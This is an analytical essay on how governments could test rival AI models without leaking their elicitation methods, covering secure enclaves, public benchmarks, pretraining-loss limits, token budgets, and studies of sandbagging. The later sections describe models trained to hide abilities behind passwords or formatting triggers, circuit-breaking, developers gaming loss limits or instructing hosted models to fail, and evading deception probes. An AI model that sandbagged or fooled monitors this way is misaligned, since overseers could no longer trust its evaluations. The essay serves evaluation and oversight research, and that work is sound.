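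The two states could run the test twice, once on each country's chips. Schnabl and colleagues discuss using several kinds of enclave so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. If the results agreed, both governments would have good reason to accept them. But the weights and the tester's method would then be on both kinds of chip, and a flaw in either chip could expose them.

### What current hardware can't secure

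In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the technical security of basic evaluations was "nearly solved in theory" but that existing chips might not be secure enough for tests between states. NVIDIA hadn't designed its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and AI chips hadn't been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in them. Scher and Thiergart thought that if the flaws couldn't be fixed, it could take several years to guarantee even that the test used the right model and leaked nothing. For fine-tuning and work on a model's internals, they suggested that inspectors in a data centre trusted by both sides might be more practical than enclaves.

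Physical attacks matter because one side, or someone it has to trust, will have the machine in its building. Schnabl and colleagues cite several published attacks on enclaves. One of them, BadRAM, uses a memory module that misreports its size, which makes the processor give access to memory it should protect. Manufacturers can fix flaws that researchers publish, but an intelligence service that found a flaw itself would have good reason to keep it secret until a rival loaded something valuable onto the machine.

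Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in July 2025. They thought states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, three of them technical. The technical ones use features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. States will probably be able to circumvent all three until research and infrastructure improve substantially, and may have to replace insecure chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, which rely on people and could be ready sooner. They might expose a rival that lied about its model, but a state can't use them to run a secret method on that model.

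*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, sounds more optimistic. Even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it found that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. It concluded that, with serious effort, they could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. However, the report is about states checking each other's compliance, and they can combine many imperfect sources of evidence to do that. A tester with a secret method can't reduce its risk this way, because a single leak is enough to expose the method.

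The most recent assessment is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, 2026. It discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies.

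Current sealed tests are least able to protect the methods that most need them. A state could reasonably risk good prompts in a sealed test today, since it would lose a few weeks of work if they leaked. Risking an unpublished training method is much harder to justify. The test would need a large cluster of enclaves, which nobody has yet demonstrated for this kind of test, and the rival would have to let code it can't read rewrite its model's weights.

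## The case for using only public methods, or measuring training instead

A tester that uses only methods its rival already has doesn't need a sealed enclave, because the rival can't learn a new method from the test. Two governments could agree on a scaffold, a token budget and a few settings, and either could then run the same test on any model it could access. The argument for this is that a good elicitation method won't stay secret for long, while both governments can use a repeatable score immediately.

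Some of what they would need already exists. The UK's AI Security Institute has urged evaluators to share their elicitation practices. It also gives away its Inspect software, so a Chinese institute can run the same agents as the British and the Americans.

### Comparing models and finding their limits

Testing two models with the same method is better for comparing them than for finding the limits of either. If a plain scaffold lowers every model's score by ten points, both scores will be too low, but the difference between them will be right. If it lowers an American model's score by five points and a Chinese model's by 15, perhaps because the scaffold's designers tried it mostly on American models, the test will overstate the American lead by ten points. The Chinese developer could show this by running its model with a better scaffold and publishing the scores from both scaffolds, but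 only if it knows exactly what the tester did.

This is good enough for a government that wants to know who is ahead, but not for one that needs to know whether a model could shut down its power grid.

A public test is also easier to prepare for. A developer that knows the scaffold and the tasks can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a low score suits it better. Testers usually address this by publishing the method and keeping some of the tasks secret.

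### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it used a public test to check that it had set the model up properly. It ran the model on cloud servers rather than through DeepSeek's own service, with reasoning at its maximum, and followed DeepSeek's recommendations for the system prompt, the randomness of the answers and other settings. It reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. A tester can make this check only with a test that both sides have.

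For multi-step tasks, CAISI used Inspect's ReAct agent, with a million tokens per task on two of the benchmarks and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. The results on the nine benchmarks were very uneven:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
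| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six benchmarks and fell more than 30 points behind on the other three. None of those three appeared in DeepSeek's own report, and DeepSeek can't freely rerun two of them. These three results explain much of why CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's figures implied two months.

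Critics can therefore object that the tests that counted most against DeepSeek are the hardest to check. DeepSeek can't tell whether the PortBench tasks were fair, or whether the ReAct agent worked badly with its model. CAISI can partly answer this. It committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did worst, and it plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench. A model is also much less likely to have seen the answers to private tasks in training than the answers to public ones. CAISI could go further by publishing a hash of the tasks before a test and releasing the tasks once it stops using them. DeepSeek could then repeat the test, though about a year late.

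A shared benchmark isn't enough, because two governments that agreed only on the tasks could still argue for months about the scores. Anyone can run SWE-Bench Verified, yet CAISI tends to get lower scores on it than other evaluators do, and thinks this is probably due to differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accounts for such differences by making separate forecasts for plain agents and for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts.

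### How quickly techniques spread

The best-known case of a training technique spreading from the United States to China took about four months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning but didn't explain how. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper on how it trained the model. DeepSeek may well have started before it saw o1, so the four months measure how far behind it was rather than how long copying takes.

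Getting the full benefit may take much longer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous commentator, broke this trend down by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning came later at Anthropic. If so, a rich company in the same city needed about a year longer to exploit a widely known technique. But many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to help from AI coding agents, and the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

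Know-how has also spread within China. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. In CAISI's SWE-Bench runs, DeepSeek's original R1 scored 25%, its later V3.1 scored 55%, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56%. Two companies with such close scores have either learned from each other, learned from the same American models or solved the same problems separately. In any of these cases, secrecy does little to keep one company's techniques from its rivals.

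All of this evidence is about training, and nobody seems to have measured how fast private elicitation methods spread. They might spread faster, since a prompt is only text. Or they might spread more slowly, because a company that trains a better model usually sells it, while a tester with a better scaffold can use it for years without telling anyone.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made a related argument in 2026 that AI companies should publish far more about how AI research is progressing, including how much pretraining, reinforcement learning and scaffolding each contribute. It expects little harm from this because industry-level technical metrics are "likely well understood" by most or all of the leading companies in both countries. It also points out that American companies used to publish this kind of information. In 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture,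 training and data in detail.

IFP was writing about metrics, not elicitation methods. Publishing that scaffolds account for, say, a fifth of recent progress is very different from publishing the best scaffold. IFP makes an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about, and the unpublished training method in the opening example would be one. It also says that people outside the companies still understand little about how models improve as companies do more reinforcement learning. Most government testers are outside the companies, so a method that is well known at OpenAI and DeepSeek could be new to the agencies that test their models.

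The case for using only public methods therefore holds for nearly all of a tester's daily work. It is weaker for the rare method that doubles a score and that the rival would need a year to find. A tester that promised to use only public methods would have to leave that method out, so it would miss the same abilities as a tester that left it out to keep it secret.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

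A state could avoid elicitation by measuring how well a model has trained instead of what it can do. On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss.

In pretraining, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict what comes next. Loss measures how wrong its predictions are. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The tester does this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text that the model hasn't seen, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, reverses the sign and averages the results:

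*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 5% adds 3.00, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the same measure expressed as *e* raised to the power *L*.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40% (*e*^−0.904). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761, which raises that probability to about 47%.

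Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, though he doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, and at the recent rate of improvement, its successors would reach 0.70 in early 2027. Pachocki suggested common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

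Pachocki didn't propose this for tests between states, but it would suit a tester that wants to keep its methods secret. The tester would bring a text and a public formula, but no prompts, scaffold or fine-tuning, so the rival would learn nothing about the tester's skill. The text would have to stay secret until the test, because a developer that wanted to avoid falling under a limit could train its model to predict that text badly. Current enclaves could probably run the test, since both sides could read all the code and only the text and the weights would need protection.

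The tested side would give up more. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Washington and Beijing might not make the same choice about their companies' best unreleased models.

Comparing losses between companies also takes some care, because their models split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model divides a page into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another divides it into 400 tokens with an average of 0.5. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the page equally well, even though the second has a much lower loss per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) warned that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look closer to a limit. OpenAI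 staff replied that this was easy to adjust for. One way would be to divide the total loss by the number of characters.

A lower loss also doesn't always mean more right answers. According to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), a more confident model scores better on perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a cautious model that gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time picks correctly on all ten and has a loss of 0.60. A confident model that gives the right answer 95% on nine questions and 5% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its loss is only 0.35. The effect is probably smaller for large models on long texts, where loss has tracked real ability fairly well.

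### The abilities that loss misses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought loss would make a poor limit by itself, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

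He set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
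| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the two companies measured loss on different texts and in different units, so losses can only be compared within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the score rose by 22 points, compared with less than five points from Anthropic's Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. An agreement that restricts dangerous models needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set only a lower bound.

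In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned in January 2025 that governments were writing AI laws on the assumption that better models would come from more pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's figures support his view of that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. Pretraining has since become important again, so a limit on loss would restrict more in 2026 than it would have in 2024, but it would still not cover improvements made after pretraining.

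Kaplan also thinks developers could make their losses look worse without weakening the model they eventually sell, for example by changing how they end the training run. They would lose little by doing so, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he agreed that deliberate sabotage on a known text would be trivial. Kaplan argues that a developer can lower a general capability score only by making its product worse or by lying, and that auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This is less reassuring between states, because a model that sandbags lowers its score without making the product worse, and a rival's auditors would have much less access than friendly ones.

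A limit on pretraining might also push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Citing Anthropic's reply, Lorica (2026) added in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Loss doesn't measure the abilities that come from reinforcement learning, so the longer the limit lasted, the less a tester could learn from loss about the finished models.

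Counting the computing power used in training needs no elicitation either, but it has become a worse measure of capability. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had contributed more to their capability than extra computing power. Stein-Perlman still prefers caps on computing power to caps on loss, partly because a cap on individual models lets a company keep finding better algorithms.

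Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a general capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would check the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host such evaluators, but neither is likely to host Chinese ones.

A capability score for a finished model also depends on elicitation. For example, according to 机器之心, Anthropic's own chart shows Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public. On that chart, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. The three-point lead may come partly from the model and partly from how well Anthropic knows how to use it.

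## How much a weaker test understates a model

A tester that holds back its best methods, or never had them, needs to know how much its results understate the model's abilities. With current models, a plain prompt probably understates them less than it did in 2023, while a small token budget understates them more than it used to. If a developer has trained its model to hide an ability, prompting may miss that ability altogether. Most of the evidence on hidden abilities comes from fairly small open-weight models that researchers altered to hide them. It shows that hiding can work, but not how often developers do it.

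### The 2023 estimate

The claim that elicitation can be worth five to twenty times more training compute comes from a December 2023 survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The survey compares techniques that other researchers had tested on different benchmarks. Ten extra points in mathematics may be worth more or less than ten extra points in general knowledge, so it converts every improvement into training compute.

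Suppose a model trained with computing power *C* scores 40%, and a technique raises its score to 50%. If a model without the technique would need *C*′ to reach 50%, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. For example, Toolformer, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain from the tools was more than 20.

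Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above five, and some were above 20. Showing a model a few solved examples gave a gain of more than 26 on one language benchmark, though less on others. Asking it to think step by step gave a gain of more than nine on many benchmarks. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and didn't have much confidence in any single figure. They also warned that a gain of five on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times more training.

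These figures are a poor guide to what a plain test misses today, because developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. Reasoning models think step by step without being told to. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on three science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times more pretraining compute. A tester who asks a plain question now gets much of that improvement. More recent studies mostly measure the effect of elicitation in benchmark points or in the length of the tasks a model can finish.

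### Prompts

Nobody seems to have tracked how the gap in test results between plain and clever prompts has changed from year to year. It has probably shrunk for models that are trying to do well, since they now do by default much of what testers used to request through clever prompts.

Prompting works much less predictably when a model is trying to fail. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) instructed four open-weight models to answer questions wrongly, then tried to get the right answers out of them. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores about 25%. In separate attempts, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's answer for it, showed it five solved examples, and fine-tuned it on correct answers using LoRA,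 a low-compute method that trains only a small number of added parameters.

| Model | Told to fail | First words written for it | Five solved examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 31% | 16% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 68% | 73% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 42% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 28% | 20% | 74% |

The same five-example method raised Qwen's score by 46 points and lowered Mistral's by nine. A tester who found this method while testing Qwen and then relied on it for Mistral would have concluded that Mistral had almost none of the knowledge tested. Fine-tuning raised all four scores, although the results varied a lot between runs.

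This experiment is relevant to testing a model on a rival's servers. A tester with the weights wouldn't instruct the model to fail. But a developer that hosts its own model could add that instruction to every query it suspected of coming from a foreign government, and the tester would see only the answers.

### Scaffolds

A better scaffold usually also uses more tokens, which makes it hard to tell which of the two helped. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) controlled for this by giving several methods the same token budget on 15 hard coding tasks, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, the model solved 80% of the tasks by sampling several answers and keeping the best, but 58% in a loop that gave it feedback on its attempts. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and sampling 78%. With 20,000, the loop solved nearly all of them.

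The difference at 5,000 tokens is only two or three tasks, so the exact figures don't mean much. The reversal is more interesting because it means a tester can't choose the best scaffold without also choosing a token budget.

In February 2025, Apollo Research separately forecast the best scores that simple and optimised agents would achieve on several benchmarks in January 2026. It used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. For simple agents it used data from its own tests of 17 models, and for optimised agents it used the best results on public leaderboards.

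Simple agents did far better than Apollo expected on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software. Apollo predicted 54% for simple agents and 87% for optimised ones, and didn't expect simple agents to reach 90% until January 2028. But GPT-5.5 scored 81% with ReAct, a free and simple agent, in CAISI's test of April 2026, even though CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'. Apollo had warned that its method left out the effect of letting models reason for longer, and some of its researchers already thought the forecasts were too low. Developers have also trained newer models to work as agents, so they probably need less help from the scaffold. And because the best models already score over 80% on this benchmark, a better scaffold can't raise their scores much.

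The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Apollo thought this was probably because few people had tried to optimise agents for Cybench. This makes it hard to estimate the elicitation gap from public results. Thousands of engineers compete to improve coding scores, but hardly anyone works publicly on improving scores for attacking power grids or designing pathogens. A small gap in those subjects may only mean that nobody has published a serious attempt to raise the scores.

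### Token budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests that the British institute had run with the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, extra tokens had rarely changed a result, because models lost track of what they were doing and didn't recover from mistakes. Newer models made productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the score by roughly the same number of points.

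McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended this work beyond hacking. They tested six models, from Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model made ten attempts at every task. When its memory filled up, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the attempts, the software showed the model whether each answer was right.

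| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
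| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so each one counted for more than eight percentage points. The gains in software were small mostly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same research, reports that increasing the budget from one million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

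That range matters because CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro at most a million tokens per task. CAISI discounts input tokens, so its limit allows more work than a million tokens would under AISI's count, but both models in that comparison could probably have scored higher with more tokens. If the stronger model would have gained more from them, the test understated the American lead as well as both countries' abilities.

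The effect is largest for hacking. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. In earlier work with the smaller budget, AISI had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months (log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings). A tester with the smaller budget would therefore see roughly what a tester with the larger one had seen a year earlier. By comparison, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

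A test with a low token limit understates a model most on long tasks, because they need the most tokens. According to AISI, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model could finish "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester that stopped at a million would have reported that no model could finish it at all.

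This gap is growing because newer models generally gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. For models released over the past year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster when AISI measured it with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. A state that kept the same small budget every year would underestimate both how good its rival's models were and how fast they were improving. Newer models still do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

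More tokens don't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a joint testing exercise published in January 2026, found that a much larger token budget only negligibly improved the success rate of a model that had regularly used up its budget on Cybench. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared hacking with defensive work, in which agents investigate an attack that has already happened. Success at hacking rose with spending, but on the defensive test, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score while spending less than some of its competitors.

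The difference may be whether a model can check its own work. An attack on a computer either succeeds or fails, and the model can see which. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated attempts added 25 points when the software marked answers right or wrong, and nine when it didn't. A biological weapons test that relies on written answers may therefore show little benefit from a larger budget. Someone with a laboratory could get much more from the same model by running experiments and giving it the results.

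A tester may also get less from a model if it spends its entire token budget on one very long attempt instead of starting again several times. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 tokens to 100 million. The systems kept improving, but by less and less, and after a certain point a fresh attempt helped more than a longer one.

Testing with a large token budget doesn't require a secret method. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average price, running a set of 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550. So a state can close one of the largest gaps in the published evidence without revealing any secrets, as long as it pays for the tokens and persuades the rival not to cut off its access.

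### Abilities locked behind a password

To test how well elicitation works on hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they can verify. They usually train one to do badly unless its prompt contains a password. They can then compare the performance a tester elicits without the password to the model's performance with it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced this approach and found that fine-tuning on a few good answers was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the answers came from a narrow subject. When testers had no good answers to train the model on but could judge its attempts, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

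Hofstätter and colleagues then made the problem harder in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built versions with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen questions. Niyigaba and colleagues used both kinds in November 2026 to compare several elicitation methods on multiple-choice questions. The models were two versions of Mistral, a base model and one trained to follow instructions. In the table, each cell gives the base model's score first:

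| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| First words written for it | 57%, 50% | 61%, 25% |
| Five solved examples | 58%, 51% | 27%, 28% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16%, 16% | 0%, 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39%, 21% | 55%, 34% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28%, 18% | 58%, 29% |
| Training a few selected components | 52%, 52% | 57%, 39% |

On the password-locked models, simple prompts beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, the opposite of what the 2024 study would suggest. Five attempts at fine-tuning the whole password-locked base model also produced scores with a standard deviation of 17 points, so a tester who tried once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. On the circuit-broken models, the five examples did badly and fine-tuning was usually among the better methods. A tester who doesn't know how a model hides its abilities therefore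 has to try several methods.

The last row of the table is an interpretability method. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that move information between words. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the heads' activity while a model answered honestly and while it tried to fail, and looked for heads whose activity rose and fell together. In all four models they studied, the links within groups of related heads became weaker when the model was failing on purpose, whichever of four methods they used to group the heads. They switched off the heads that had lost the most links, then trained small replacements for them on correct answers.

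This method beat ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four locked models and gave steadier results. But on the password-locked models it did no better than showing the model five solved examples, which requires no access to the weights. An advanced method isn't always worth the secrets it might reveal, though the tester can't know that in advance. On the circuit-broken model trained to follow instructions, the interpretability method scored five points higher than any other.

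These models have about 24 billion parameters or fewer, the tasks are multiple-choice, and the passwords are artificial, so the results don't show how a frontier model would hide its skill at a long hacking task.

For a model that isn't hiding its abilities, specialised training raises test scores more in some subjects than in others. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, the model's biology scores rose a lot but its hacking scores barely changed. That model is now more than a year old, so the result may not hold for the best models of 2026.

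### The auditing games

Researchers from the AI Security Institute, the research non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a more realistic contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. A blue team of three or four people received the weights and had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tasks.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. Both were altered copies of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on most tasks unless its prompt began with a password made up of symbols. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and it showed its full ability on those if the descriptions of its tools were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

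The other three models were honest, but the red team had made them look odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small Llama model padded with layers that did nothing, so it seemed far too weak for its size.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could do almost anything except train the models. It classified one of the five correctly. It accused all three honest models and declared Cedar the only one fit for release. The team had tried many prompts, including Bible verses, but some honest models improved more than Cedar did. It had also trained probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes flagged Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to change its mind.

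In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which revealed that it had been underperforming. The team didn't have time to train Oak on a hacking task, so it trained Oak on other subjects. Oak's hacking didn't improve, so the team withdrew its correct accusation. The team finished with two correct judgments out of five.

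After the game, the researchers trained Oak on one successful hacking attempt, and its score rose by about 35 points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training wasn't ability that Oak had been hiding. Baobab, which was honest, also gained 10 points on hard science questions after training on one example.

The reason a model scores higher after fine-tuning matters more for accusing a rival than for preparing against one. A state that wants to know how dangerous a model could become can fine-tune it and plan for the higher score, whatever caused the increase. But to prove that its rival cheated, the state has to show that the model was hiding the ability, and a jump after fine-tuning doesn't show that.

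A real rival could be harder to catch than the red team. The rules barred the red team from training its models to fool the probes, but a real developer could do so. The correct answers also came from a stronger model, Claude, and a state testing a rival's best model may have no stronger model to supply them. The researchers warned that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

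The game suggests that the tester's access matters more than the secrecy of its methods. Fine-tuning on one example is not a secret method, yet it worked where 160 hours of prompting and probing had failed.

### Settings missing from published tests

A government that can't test a rival's model itself may rely on published results. To judge how much those results understate the model's abilities, it needs to know how the testers elicited them, but academic papers rarely describe this.

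Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models on subjects such as medicine, law and coding. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details and checked samples of its work against human coders and other models. Of the papers on models that can reason at length, only 2.2% reported in the abstract whether that feature was on, and 21.2% of those with full text available reported it there. Only 5.6% of the full texts on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (about 1.2%) reported every setting that applied. Among papers from 2026, the share was 3%.

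Many of the papers also tested old models. On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, the typical paper's best model was about ten points behind the best one available at the time of testing. That is roughly a third larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated them. Among the papers that did include dates, the gap was only 3.5 points.

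Government testers such as CAISI and AISI report much more than this. They usually publish their scaffolds and token budgets, so a reader can at least see what kind of elicitation is missing.

Gringras and Salahshoor also tried to show how the effects of missing settings could compound. They took a published score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, such as a worse scaffold and no tools. Multiplying the losses together left a score of 9.9%. They offered this as an illustration, and it shouldn't be used as an estimate of the elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are interpolated from other results and several steps also switch to a weaker model. The step for a worse scaffold, for instance, cuts the score almost in half, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

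## Setting a safety margin for a weaker test

A tester can use only public methods on a rival's model and add a safety margin to the score for what its best, private methods might have found. It sets the margin by running both sets of methods on models it controls and measuring how much more the private ones find.

METR (2024) suggested a similar safety margin for tests of companies' models. The margin covered dangerous abilities that someone, such as the developer or an attacker who had stolen the weights, might unlock after the test. METR roughly estimated these gains using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Some developers also leave themselves room for error. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses "alert thresholds" to warn the developer that a model may reach a critical level before the next risk assessment. The developer may adjust these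 thresholds if faster progress makes its "safety buffer" too small.

Let *S* again be the measured score, this time from public methods, and *G* the margin that covers the elicitation gap. If *T* is the score at which the model would count as dangerous, the tester clears the model only if

*S* + *G* < *T*.

A model that the tester can't clear isn't necessarily dangerous, but the tester can't rule it out.

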